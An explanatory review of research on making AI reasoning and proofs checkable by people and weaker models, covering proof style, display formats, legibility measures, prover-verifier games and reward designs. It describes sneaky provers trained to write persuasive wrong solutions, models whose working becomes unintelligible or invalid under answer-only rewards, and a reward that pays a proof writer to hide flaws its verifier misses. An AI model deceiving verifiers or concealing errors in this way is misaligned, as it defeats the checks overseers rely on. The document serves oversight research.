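An expert judged that checking the AI proof was no easier than finding a proof, although checking is supposed to be easier. The comparison is a little unfair, because the expert now knew which answer to aim for and may have picked up some intuition from the AI proof. People also find their own proofs easier to remember. But the expert's two-page version shows that the theorem didn't need so much notation. The expert thought that a human mathematician would at some point have decided that the argument was getting too complicated and looked for a simpler one.

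### AI proofs and Heath's Euclid

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, examined whether AI proofs have a style of their own, using the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Thomas Heath's English translation gives a proof and a list of citations for each proposition. The researchers had three models prove every proposition without seeing Heath's proofs. A model could cite Euclid's definitions, his postulates and common notions (the axioms), and any earlier proposition.

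An AI judge then compared each proof with Heath's and put it in one of four categories:

- **Perfect match:** it cites exactly the same items.
- **Granularity difference:** it follows the same route but cites in finer or coarser detail.
- **Path difference:** it is valid but takes a different route.
- **Error:** it has a logical defect.

Claude Opus 4.6 proved the whole set three times, and the other two models proved it once each. For Opus, two human experts reviewed all the errors and a sample of the path differences.

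| Run | Perfect match | Granularity | Path | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, first | 22 | 319 | 115 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6, second | 18 | 320 | 120 | 7 |
| Opus 4.6, third | 24 | 295 | 136 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 28 | 403 | 34 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 295 | 161 | 0 |

In every run, most proofs followed the same route as Heath's but with steps of a different size. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Heath's. Opus's proofs averaged 568 words, against 314 for Heath, 375 for GPT-6 Astra and 702 for Fable. The median citation in an Opus proof was to something 61 places earlier in the *Elements*, compared with 38 in Heath.

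Proposition 18 of Book V shows the difference. It states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Heath's proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier propositions about ratios. The AI proof verifies directly that the new ratios satisfy Euclid's definition of equal ratios. The two proofs share no citations.

Some of the gap between 40% and 13% may arise because Heath leaves many definitions and axioms implicit, whereas the models had instructions to list everything they used. That can't be the whole explanation, because the AI proofs also cited more distant results when the researchers counted only citations of propositions. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

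Li and colleagues expect this style to make proofs harder to read, but they didn't test this with readers. As with step size, the effect probably depends on the reader.

### Explanations that let the reader verify

Outside research mathematics, people more often ask a model for an answer and get an explanation with it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that the explanation seldom helps people judge the answer, according to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026). People given an AI's advice and explanation rarely make better decisions than both the person alone and the AI alone, and Fok and Weld thought this was because most explanations don't let the person verify the advice.

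Suppose a model says that a mushroom is safe to eat because it is a chanterelle. Someone who can't identify a chanterelle still can't check the claim, though they may feel more confident. If the model instead points out a feature that rules out the poisonous lookalikes, and the person can see that feature, they have something to check. On this view, a longer or clearer explanation is useful only if it lets readers check something they otherwise couldn't, or couldn't as easily.

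### Testing four displays on 125 people

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a solution's on-screen format affects how well people check it. They gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, decided whether each was correct, and named the faulty step if it wasn't.

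The first format was ordinary text. The second divided the text into steps that the reader could move through one at a time. The third turned the solution into lines resembling computer code, and the fourth drew it as a graph, with quantities as nodes and calculations as links. The last three also showed the problem and a summary of its key numbers alongside the solution, with each quantity in its own colour wherever it appeared.

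| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. They didn't differ significantly from each other in the share of correct verdicts, and no format was significantly faster than plain text. The statistics need some caution because the paper gives the same overall test result for verdicts, locating errors and time, and at least two of those are probably misprints.

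Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, which makes the verdicts hard to interpret. Someone who marked everything wrong without reading would have scored 90%, higher than any group. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted each student to see nine types of error, and thought that adding nine correct solutions would tire them out. Each student therefore judged only one correct solution, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how often students marked correct solutions wrong.

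The figures for finding the faulty step are better evidence. The solutions had four to seven steps, so guessing would find the faulty one at most a quarter of the time. The rise from 66% to 85% means readers of the graph located more errors, which greater suspicion alone would not have caused.

### Judging answers with and without the working

Every student in that experiment saw some kind of explanation, so it can't show whether an explanation is better than none. Zhu and colleagues compared the two with 19 students who had passed a screening test. They used 40 answers by language models to competition problems from MATH-500. Half were wrong, and the models had made the mistakes themselves. Each student judged eight answers with the model's working and eight without it, with up to four minutes for each and no scratch paper or calculator.

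The students were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four answers out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it is no real evidence that the working did harm. But a large benefit looks unlikely for these students on these problems. They could often work out the answer themselves, and then had little need of the model's working. The comparison covers only accuracy, so the working could still have helped students reach the same verdicts in less time.

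Three small language models judged the same 40 answers. When they had to reply at once, they were right 55.0% of the time with the answer alone and 84.8% of the time with the working as well. When they could reason briefly first, they were right 85.0% of the time with the answer alone. Seeing the working therefore improved their accuracy about as much as brief reasoning of their own. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since an explanation helps most when the reader hasn't already done the reasoning it contains.

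### A balanced measure of verifiability

Average accuracy across all answers can make a careless rater look good. If a model gets 90% of questions right, a rater who accepts every answer is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly before seeing the working. For each group, they measure the rater's accuracy after seeing the working, then take the plain average of the four. A rater who accepts everything scores 100% on the two groups of right answers and 0% on the two groups of wrong ones, which averages to 50%.

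The next table shows the measure for Tulu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K. It compares the model after training to imitate good answers with the same model after further training on which of two answers people prefer. Each percentage is the share of verdicts that were correct after the raters had seen the model's working. All the raters were language models.

| Tulu's answer | Verdict before seeing the working | After imitation | After preference training |
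|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 71.7% | 60.2% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 87.2% | 82.4% |
| Right | Rejected | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| Right | Accepted | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Balanced score | | 85.4% | 82.3% |

Preference training raised the share of questions that Tulu answered correctly from 66% to 82%, but raters then missed more of the remaining errors. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made wrong solutions more fluent and so removed clues to the errors. The trained model may also have stopped making obvious mistakes but not subtle ones, which would make the remaining errors harder to catch even if its writing hadn't changed.

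The same doubt applies to their comparison of seven models, in which the more accurate models tended to get lower balanced scores. DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% of GSM8K questions correctly but had a balanced score of only 57%. Its few wrong answers count for half of that score, and they are likely to be on unusually hard or ambiguous questions. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick on MATH-500, where it answered 90% of questions correctly and had the highest balanced score of the seven.

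### Rewriting the working

Zhu and colleagues then had a small model rewrite the working in different ways, changing only the presentation and keeping the final answer. They tried numbered steps with one inference each, simpler wording with the repetition removed, and a more formal style.

Two other methods added information. In *reflect-and-rephrase*, the rewriting model compares the solution with several alternative solutions to the same problem, then rewrites the original and marks where the solutions disagree. In *oracle-rephrase*, the rewriting model lists the factual claims in the text, and a stronger model labels each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewrite includes a visible note beside every doubtful claim.

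The table shows the range of changes in the balanced score, in percentage points, across the three models whose answers were rewritten. MMLU and TruthfulQA are sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test factual knowledge.

| Rewrite | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −1.0 to +3.0 | −4.7 to −1.7 | +0.2 to +3.7 | −1.4 to +2.2 |
| Simpler wording | −1.7 to +2.0 | −8.0 to −5.8 | 0.0 to +4.3 | −1.1 to +2.6 |
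| Formal style | −0.3 to +2.8 | −4.0 to −1.5 | +0.9 to +2.9 | −1.1 to +0.9 |
| Alternative solutions | +2.4 to +6.1 | +2.7 to +8.3 | 0.0 to +3.6 | −6.9 to +0.7 |
| Fact checks | not tested | not tested | +4.5 to +8.6 | +2.6 to +6.9 |

On GSM8K, all three style changes reduced accuracy. Numbered steps did the most harm on wrong answers that the raters had accepted beforehand, where accuracy fell by 6 to 18 points, so numbering the steps can apparently make a wrong solution more convincing.

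Alternative solutions helped with mathematics but not with facts. If two calculations disagree, at least one is wrong, and a reader can look for the line where they first differ. A factual explanation is a set of separate claims, and the rewriting model could not reliably tell which were false until a stronger model checked them. Both successful methods give the reader part of another verifier's work. The improvement is real, but it requires extra computation and depends on that verifier being right.

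Expressions of doubt were much less useful. The researchers used three measures of confidence to pick out the models' least confident answers, then had the models rewrite those answers to sound uncertain. This usually worked no better than making every answer sound uncertain, because the confidence measures often failed to identify wrong answers.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The displays helped people in one study, but numbered steps did not help raters in the other. The studies differ in at least four ways that could explain the different results.

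Zhou and colleagues used solutions in which researchers had inserted a single mistake of a known type, such as a wrong operation or a wrong unit. A display that puts every number beside its source in the problem is well suited to exposing such mistakes. It might help less with a solution that starts from a misreading of the question and is consistent after that. This is plausible but untested, since nobody has tried the displays on mistakes that a model made unprompted. The formats didn't differ significantly on any one type of error, but each student saw only one example of each type, so the experiment could have detected only large differences.

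A reader who rejects 85% of solutions at random would be right 78% of the time if nine in ten solutions are wrong, and 50% of the time if half are. A display that only made readers more suspicious could therefore have raised the share of correct verdicts in the first study but not in the second. Greater suspicion may explain some of the rise in correct verdicts, but it can't explain why readers also found the faulty step more often.

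**Highlighting and layout.** The numbered steps that Zhu and colleagues tested were plain text. The stepwise display also had colours, a summary and the problem alongside, and no group saw that display without those extras. Readers of the code-like format did about as well as the others even though it didn't show one step at a time, which suggests that doing so wasn't essential. Students mostly said that they liked the colours and the summary, but that doesn't show that these features helped them find errors.

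Only language models judged the rewritten texts. A model doesn't lose its place in a paragraph or have to scroll back to the question, so a better layout helps it less than it would help a person. Zhu and colleagues found moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.50) between their model raters and the 19 students, but those students saw the original working, so their verdicts don't show whether people and models would react alike to numbered steps.

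The last two differences are the most convincing explanations because they apply directly to the conflicting results. If they are right, the contradiction is only apparent. Numbering the steps gives the reader nothing new to check against, whereas the displays made it easier to compare each step with the problem. Both results would follow from Fok and Weld's argument. A direct test would show people the same solutions in plain, numbered and coloured text, with natural errors in half of the solutions, and record how long each reader took.

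### Whether a weaker model can finish the argument

Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers measure legibility with weaker models alone. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on problems from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic questions in an American law school entrance exam. They left out the leading commercial models because those models' developers reveal only summaries of the traces.

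Their measure, *transfer utility*, depends on how much of a trace a weaker model needs before it can finish the problem. They take a trace that ended in the right answer, show the weaker model only the beginning, and let it continue. They repeat this with longer and longer beginnings. If μ(x) is the share of problems that the weaker model gets right after seeing the first x% of the trace, then

transfer utility = average of μ(x) over x = 2, 4, 6, …, 100.

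In an invented example with four cutting points, two traces both end with the right answer, but the key steps come late in the second.

| Share of the trace shown | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough trace | 30% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Terse trace | 10% | 10% | 20% | 100% | 35% |

The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion. More accurate reasoning models tended to produce traces with lower transfer utility (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but came eleventh for transfer. OpenReasoning-32B came eighth for accuracy but second for transfer. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which came third for accuracy and first for transfer.

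Concise traces often left out what the weaker model needed. Magistral-Small wrote some of the shortest traces and had the lowest transfer utility, while the three models with the highest transfer utility wrote the three longest sets of traces. Length alone doesn't explain the ranking, which stayed fairly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length. It also stayed similar when they excluded every beginning that already contained the answer.

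Transfer utility does not account for reading time, however. It measures position as a percentage, so half of a long trace counts the same as half of a short one. OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens per trace on average and Gemma-3-12B wrote 686, so half of an average OpenReasoning-32B trace is about four times as long as an entire average Gemma-3-12B trace.

### From finishing an argument to catching its errors

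Transfer utility also doesn't directly measure whether readers catch errors, because the researchers calculate it only on correct traces. A style of reasoning that easily leads a weaker model to the right answer might lead it just as easily to a wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues therefore separately tested whether weak models could judge the correctness of complete traces. Some of the wrong traces contained a mistake that Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted and carried through to the conclusion. Others were natural failures on problems that most of the 12 models got wrong.

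In mathematics, the weak models judged traces more accurately when the model that wrote them had high transfer utility. With Phi-3-Mini as the judge, transfer utility's correlation with precision (the share of flagged traces that were wrong) was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Its correlations with recall (the share of wrong traces that were flagged) were weaker, at 0.62 and 0.71. On the logic questions with planted errors, precision still rose with transfer utility, but recall didn't. High transfer utility therefore seems to predict few false alarms by a weak reader better than it predicts few missed errors. These correlations are based on at most a dozen models, and they don't show that raising a model's transfer utility would make its errors easier to catch.

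For the science questions, no positive relationship remained after the researchers controlled for length. They think the weak judges lacked the facts. This matches Zhu and colleagues' finding that, for factual questions, clearer writing didn't reliably help but an outside check did.

The test also gives some support to the worry that planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. When GPT-OSS-120B was the author, Phi-3-Mini's F1 score fell from 0.83 on planted errors to 0.47 on natural ones. For DeepSeek-R1 it fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. The natural errors came from harder problems, which could explain part of the drop, but results from planted errors may well overstate a verifier's ability.

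Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether existing reward models, including a process reward model, give higher scores to traces with high transfer utility. The correlation was close to zero among problems that all 12 models had solved. Training a model on those scores therefore does not encourage it to write reasoning that a weaker reader can follow.

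## Training models to write checkable arguments

Most training for reasoning rewards only the final answer. A program compares it with the known answer, and the reward is the same whether the solution is clear or incomprehensible.

### What answer rewards produce

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family in this way on school mathematics problems. It became much more accurate, but it also started solving each problem in several ways within one response. Later in training, its text was largely unintelligible, although its final answers were still right.

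The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. They were slower and less accurate on solutions the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before. They made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same study. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

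In *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) suggest that the repetition arises because a model that is rewarded for correct answers and not penalized for length learns to write redundant text rather than risk an error.

A right answer can also come with working that doesn't support it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied this with computer-generated word problems whose working a program can check line by line. One problem has 21 manatees in each salt marsh and 21 salivary glands in each manatee. If a model counting a manatee's organs uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, it will get the right total, but the checker will reject the step.

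The researchers trained small models to imitate worked solutions with up to 15 operations. For some models, they scrambled the opening sentences of every solution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems of three lengths.

| Working in the training examples | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
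| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| None | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The checker rejected every solution from models trained on scrambled text. But the model trained with 10% scrambling was as accurate as one trained on valid working, and far more accurate than one that wrote no working. The text evidently helped the model reach the answer without being a valid argument for it. Even the model trained only on valid working gave invalid working for 31.6% of its correct answers on problems with 23 operations. In just over half of those cases, a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the working with the problem.

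The experiment shows that working can help a model even when it is useless to a reader. It doesn't show the effect of rewarding answers, because these models learned by imitation. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) studied reward training directly and concluded that rewarding answers alone is not enough to make the reasoning verifiable or to make the answer depend on it.

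### A game with two provers

Kirchner and colleagues tried to reward checkability as well, with a game adapted from a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and colleagues. A large model plays one of two roles, depending on its instructions. As the *helpful prover*, it should write correct solutions that convince a verifier, and as the *sneaky prover*, it should write wrong solutions that also convince the verifier. The verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

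The sneaky prover gives the verifier persuasive mistakes to learn from. A verifier trained only on honest mistakes might rely on superficial signs of quality, and the helpful prover could then get high scores by imitating those signs.

To state the aim exactly, let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right final answer to problem x, and 0 otherwise. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. The helpful prover h is checkable if two conditions hold for every problem x:

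- **Completeness:** c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** if any prover of the same kind writes a solution z with c(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0.

"Of the same kind" means the verifier doesn't have to withstand a model more capable than the one it is paired with. The definition also doesn't require the steps to be correct. A solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes has the right answer, so a perfect verifier in this game would accept it.

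### What the equilibrium theorem says

In the theoretical version of the game, the verifier loses points whenever its score differs from c. A prover earns more for any solution that suits its role than for any that doesn't, and among those that do, it earns more for the ones the verifier scores higher.

The verifier commits to a strategy first, and the provers then choose the strategies that maximize their reward. Economists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its strategy. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the players are in such an equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness both hold.

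Because the verifier moves first, it must judge every possible solution correctly to avoid losing points. If it gives some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover can find and submit that solution, and the verifier loses points. A verifier that scores every right solution 1 and every wrong one 0 loses nothing, so the verifier's best strategy against the best possible replies has no such weaknesses. If the verifier moved second, it would only need to judge the solutions submitted correctly, and could be wrong about all the others.

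The proof assumes that a prover can submit any solution to any problem, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. Real models can find only some of the possible solutions, and nothing guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium. The theorem also places no limit on the verifier's ability. A verifier that solved every problem itself would meet both conditions, and the helpful prover could then submit an answer with no explanation. The game can therefore encourage useful explanations only if the verifier is too weak to judge answers without them.

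### How the rounds work

Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of both, drawn from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier. Both start each round from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. Each new round adds incorrect solutions that fooled the previous verifier.

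OpenAI gives examples based on one problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover worked out Shawna's age correctly and then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in that solution is right, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the mistake.

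The reward in the experiments differs from the one in the theorem. For each problem, the prover writes several solutions, and the researchers subtract the average verifier score from each score. Any solution below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gets its margin as a reward if it suits the prover's role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions:

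| Final answer | Score above or below average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Wrong | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Right | −0.3 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing is penalized more than a convincing wrong one. This violates the theorem's assumption and may be one reason the method reduces accuracy somewhat.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two provers developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise which prover wrote an argument instead of looking for errors. A very small classifier could tell the provers apart throughout training with this reward. With the reward in the table, it could still do so at the end of the first round, but its accuracy was close to chance by the last.

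### What people could check

In the main human experiment, 75 people made 15,983 judgements under the 45-second limit. They saw correct and incorrect solutions in roughly equal numbers. With each round of training, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as solutions from before training, while the prover had become substantially more accurate.

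This is encouraging because the prover was trained to write for a small model, with no people involved, and people still benefited. The incorrect solutions in this experiment came from the helpful prover's attempts at correct solutions, so the result covers natural errors.

The evidence about deceptive solutions is much weaker. People judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately in later rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a potentially flawed pilot. Only ten people took part, and they had a minute for each solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline in accuracy. Practice could also have improved their judgment and hidden a larger decline.

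The same pilot supplied the human results for a version of the game without roles, in which the prover only tried to get high scores. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. If that result holds up, a verifier can become more robust without the text becoming easier for people to judge.

### How small the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues measured a verifier's size by the computation used in its original training, relative to the prover's.

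| Verifier's size | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds |
| Same as the prover | Accurate provers, poor legibility, no gain in robustness |

The prover paired with the smallest verifier filled its solutions with promises to introduce "useful notations" and then got the arithmetic wrong. A verifier that weak may be unable to check a solution at all, so the prover can get it to accept wrong solutions by using empty phrases. At the other extreme, a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier just like itself. The researchers say they didn't tune the settings for every size, so poor settings may explain some of the failures.

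Larger verifiers within the workable range were harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack them in three ways. After the initial round, none of these attacks found a weakness in a verifier 1/100 the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier 1/1,000 the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round. Three attacks can't show that the soundness condition is met, because it covers every prover of the same kind.

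### The legibility tax

The final helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only on answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training only on answers.

The tax could be smaller in practice, because the researchers had the prover solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. The prover may therefore have avoided calculations that would have helped it but confused the verifier. The researchers suggest letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into a readable justification.

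The 2024 experiment is best seen as a starting point. It tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, on one set of easy problems with known answers. The method also needs known answers to show the verifier which solutions are wrong, so it doesn't directly apply to open problems.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the suggestion into practice. They first train a solver on answers alone, then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution to convince a small verifier, but must keep the final answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer and writes convincing solutions that reach a wrong one.

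Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness so that the verifier only has to accept the translator's solution when its answer is right. In the original game, a prover that gets a problem wrong can't be perfectly checkable. Under the new definition, they prove an equilibrium theorem like the earlier one, in which the translator also always keeps the solver's answer.

| System | Correct answers |
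|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Original type of game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the 1,024 test problems, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. The original type of game achieved only about a quarter of the solver's improvement, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the original game didn't let the model reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of the loss, so the 22.3% figure probably overstates the tax.

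Their experiment provides much less evidence about legibility. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for the solver and translators and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as the verifier, ran two rounds, and didn't test people. The translations generally became shorter and better organised, and the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing wrong solutions. These are hopeful signs, but a short, well-organised solution can still be hard to check. With an even smaller verifier, Kim and Lee saw limited improvement in legibility.

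When the solver is wrong, the translator has to keep the wrong answer, and in the theoretical game it gets a higher reward for making that answer more convincing. The experimental reward instead deducts points when a wrong answer scores above average. But it deducts a flat 2 when a wrong answer scores below average, and with four attempts per problem, the deduction for an above-average score is always less than 2. The translator therefore does best by making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average. A reward that made it flag doubtful steps would help the reader more.

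### Whether the rewrite has to report the working

A translated argument can hide how the model found its answer. If the solver cancelled the sixes in 16/64, the translator could correctly divide both numbers by 16 instead. Kim and Lee call such a translation faithful because the final answer is the same, even though it keeps none of the original reasoning.

A reader who only wants to check a conclusion doesn't need the history of how the model reached it. Mathematicians also leave failed attempts out of published proofs. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, meaning whether a text describes the model's reasoning, and note that a text can have either without the other.

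The objection is stronger when someone uses the text to judge the model, because a developer who read only translations would miss bad habits that happened to give right answers. The translator in Pseudo-Formalization has to preserve mistakes because the aim is to check the original proof, whereas Kim and Lee's translator only has to support the original answer.

Keeping the final answer barely constrains the translation of a proof, because the problem already states what to prove. A translator could replace a flawed proof with a different, valid one, which would help a reader who wanted the theorem, or with a flawed one that the verifier accepts. Comparing answers wouldn't show which proofs are correct, so the developer would need another way to decide.

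### Rewarding proofs that a program accepts

The verifier in these games is a trained model, so the provers can exploit whatever it failed to learn. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a fixed program whose soundness has been proved in advance. The paper calls a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and convinces the program that the answer is correct.

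Their test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 48 and 18 it is 6. To prove this, the model supplies two whole numbers, −1 and 3, such that

48 × (−1) + 18 × 3 = 6.

The program checks the equation and checks that 6 divides both 48 and 18. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. A model that output 3 could never supply a proof, because every integer combination of 48 and 18 is a multiple of 6.

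Amit and colleagues trained a tiny model, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with their working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the last version, the model also learned the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the two numbers. The model can use these steps to work out the proof, but the system removes them before sending it to the verifier. Someone who accepted only proved answers would get a correct answer 3.8 percentage points less often than with the model trained on answers alone, but would never accept a wrong one.

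This reward is very hard to game because fluent writing alone earns nothing, and a wrong answer can pass only if the program has a bug or checks something other than what the user wants. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that soundness has to hold against every prover, whereas researchers measure the model's ability to convince the program only over a particular distribution of inputs. A self-proving model may therefore fail to prove many right answers on unfamiliar problems, but the program will still reject wrong ones.

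The drawback is that somebody has to design a proof system for each task. Amit and colleagues also trained a separate model for each one. Their approach suits calculations with a compact certificate, but it doesn't help with a prose argument that no program can check.

### Rewarding proofs that a model accepts

For proofs in ordinary mathematical language, a developer can use a trained verifier as the source of the reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematicians score machine-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or missing details) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict its score, with a reward of

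1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

The verifier can earn this reward in full for a flawed proof by giving the proof the right score and inventing the errors. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The model that gave these ratings also supplied part of the reward, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the reports improved.

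The proof writer has to submit a review of its own work along with each proof. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward is

0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the predicted score) × (quality of the review).

The writer receives a reward of 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate review. For a fatally flawed proof, it receives 0.24 if it correctly identifies the flaw and nothing if it claims that the proof is perfect. If the verifier finds the flaw, the writer therefore gets a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming that the proof is perfect.

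If the verifier misses the flaw, the proof scores 1 and a review that reports the flaw counts as inaccurate, so the model gets a higher reward for hiding it. Let q be the chance that the verifier misses a particular fatal flaw. The first part of the reward does not depend on the review. Assuming that an accurate review gets full marks for quality, admitting the flaw adds 0.24(1 − q) on average and hiding it adds 0.24q. Hiding it earns a higher reward on average when q is above one half, so this reward encourages honesty only about errors that the verifier can usually find.

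To keep improving the verifier, Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof and had a model check the errors it reported. This process produced labels automatically. In the last two rounds of training, they completely replaced human labels, and quality checks showed that they agreed well with experts' judgments. By experts' assessment of its proofs, the resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

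The reward encourages rigour, because the scoring rules require clear justification for every step, but it doesn't directly encourage proofs that a weaker reader can follow easily. The writer starts as a copy of the verifier, so the two are the same size, and in the prover-verifier game a verifier of the prover's own size led to poor legibility. A proof could satisfy such a verifier and still bury the main idea in routine detail, as the First Proof referees complained. Measuring how much of the proof a weaker model needs, or how well it spots errors, would better reflect what a person needs.

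### Rewarding brevity

Developers can also reward shorter text. This is relatively safe with formal proofs, because a program can reject any shortened version that is no longer valid. A model could earn the reward by removing unused lemmas or finding a simpler argument. It could also replace several stated facts with one powerful tactic, which would make the proof shorter but slower to check and harder to read.

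In the earlier example of √((x − 1)²) + |x − 2| = 1, a reward for brevity would favour the two Lean commands over the more readable declarative proof. The developer also has to fix the theorem and its definitions in advance, or the model could shorten its proof by proving something easier.

For ordinary reasoning, no kernel checks that the shorter version still holds together. Li and colleagues, who cut the length of a small model's traces by 56%, compare each solution with the median length of the correct solutions to the same problem. A solution of length L that exceeds this target T loses

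λ × (L − T) / T,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A solution of 1,500 tokens with a target of 1,000 loses 0.5λ. The method divides this loss among the steps, with more going to steps that did little to raise the model's confidence in the right answer.

The target falls as the model's solutions get shorter. Unless the solutions are all about the same length, some correct ones will always be longer than the median, so some pressure to shorten them remains. A model could respond by dropping justifications that only a reader needs.

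Yue and colleagues reward each step for how much it changes the model's success rate, rather than using length targets, which they say may damage the reasoning. They cut a reasoning trace at words such as "however", "so" and "wait", then have the model answer several times from each cut to measure the success rate. If the rate goes from 25% to 75% over a step, that step gets a reward of 0.5. If the rate stays the same, the step gets a reduced share of the next big change within a few steps.

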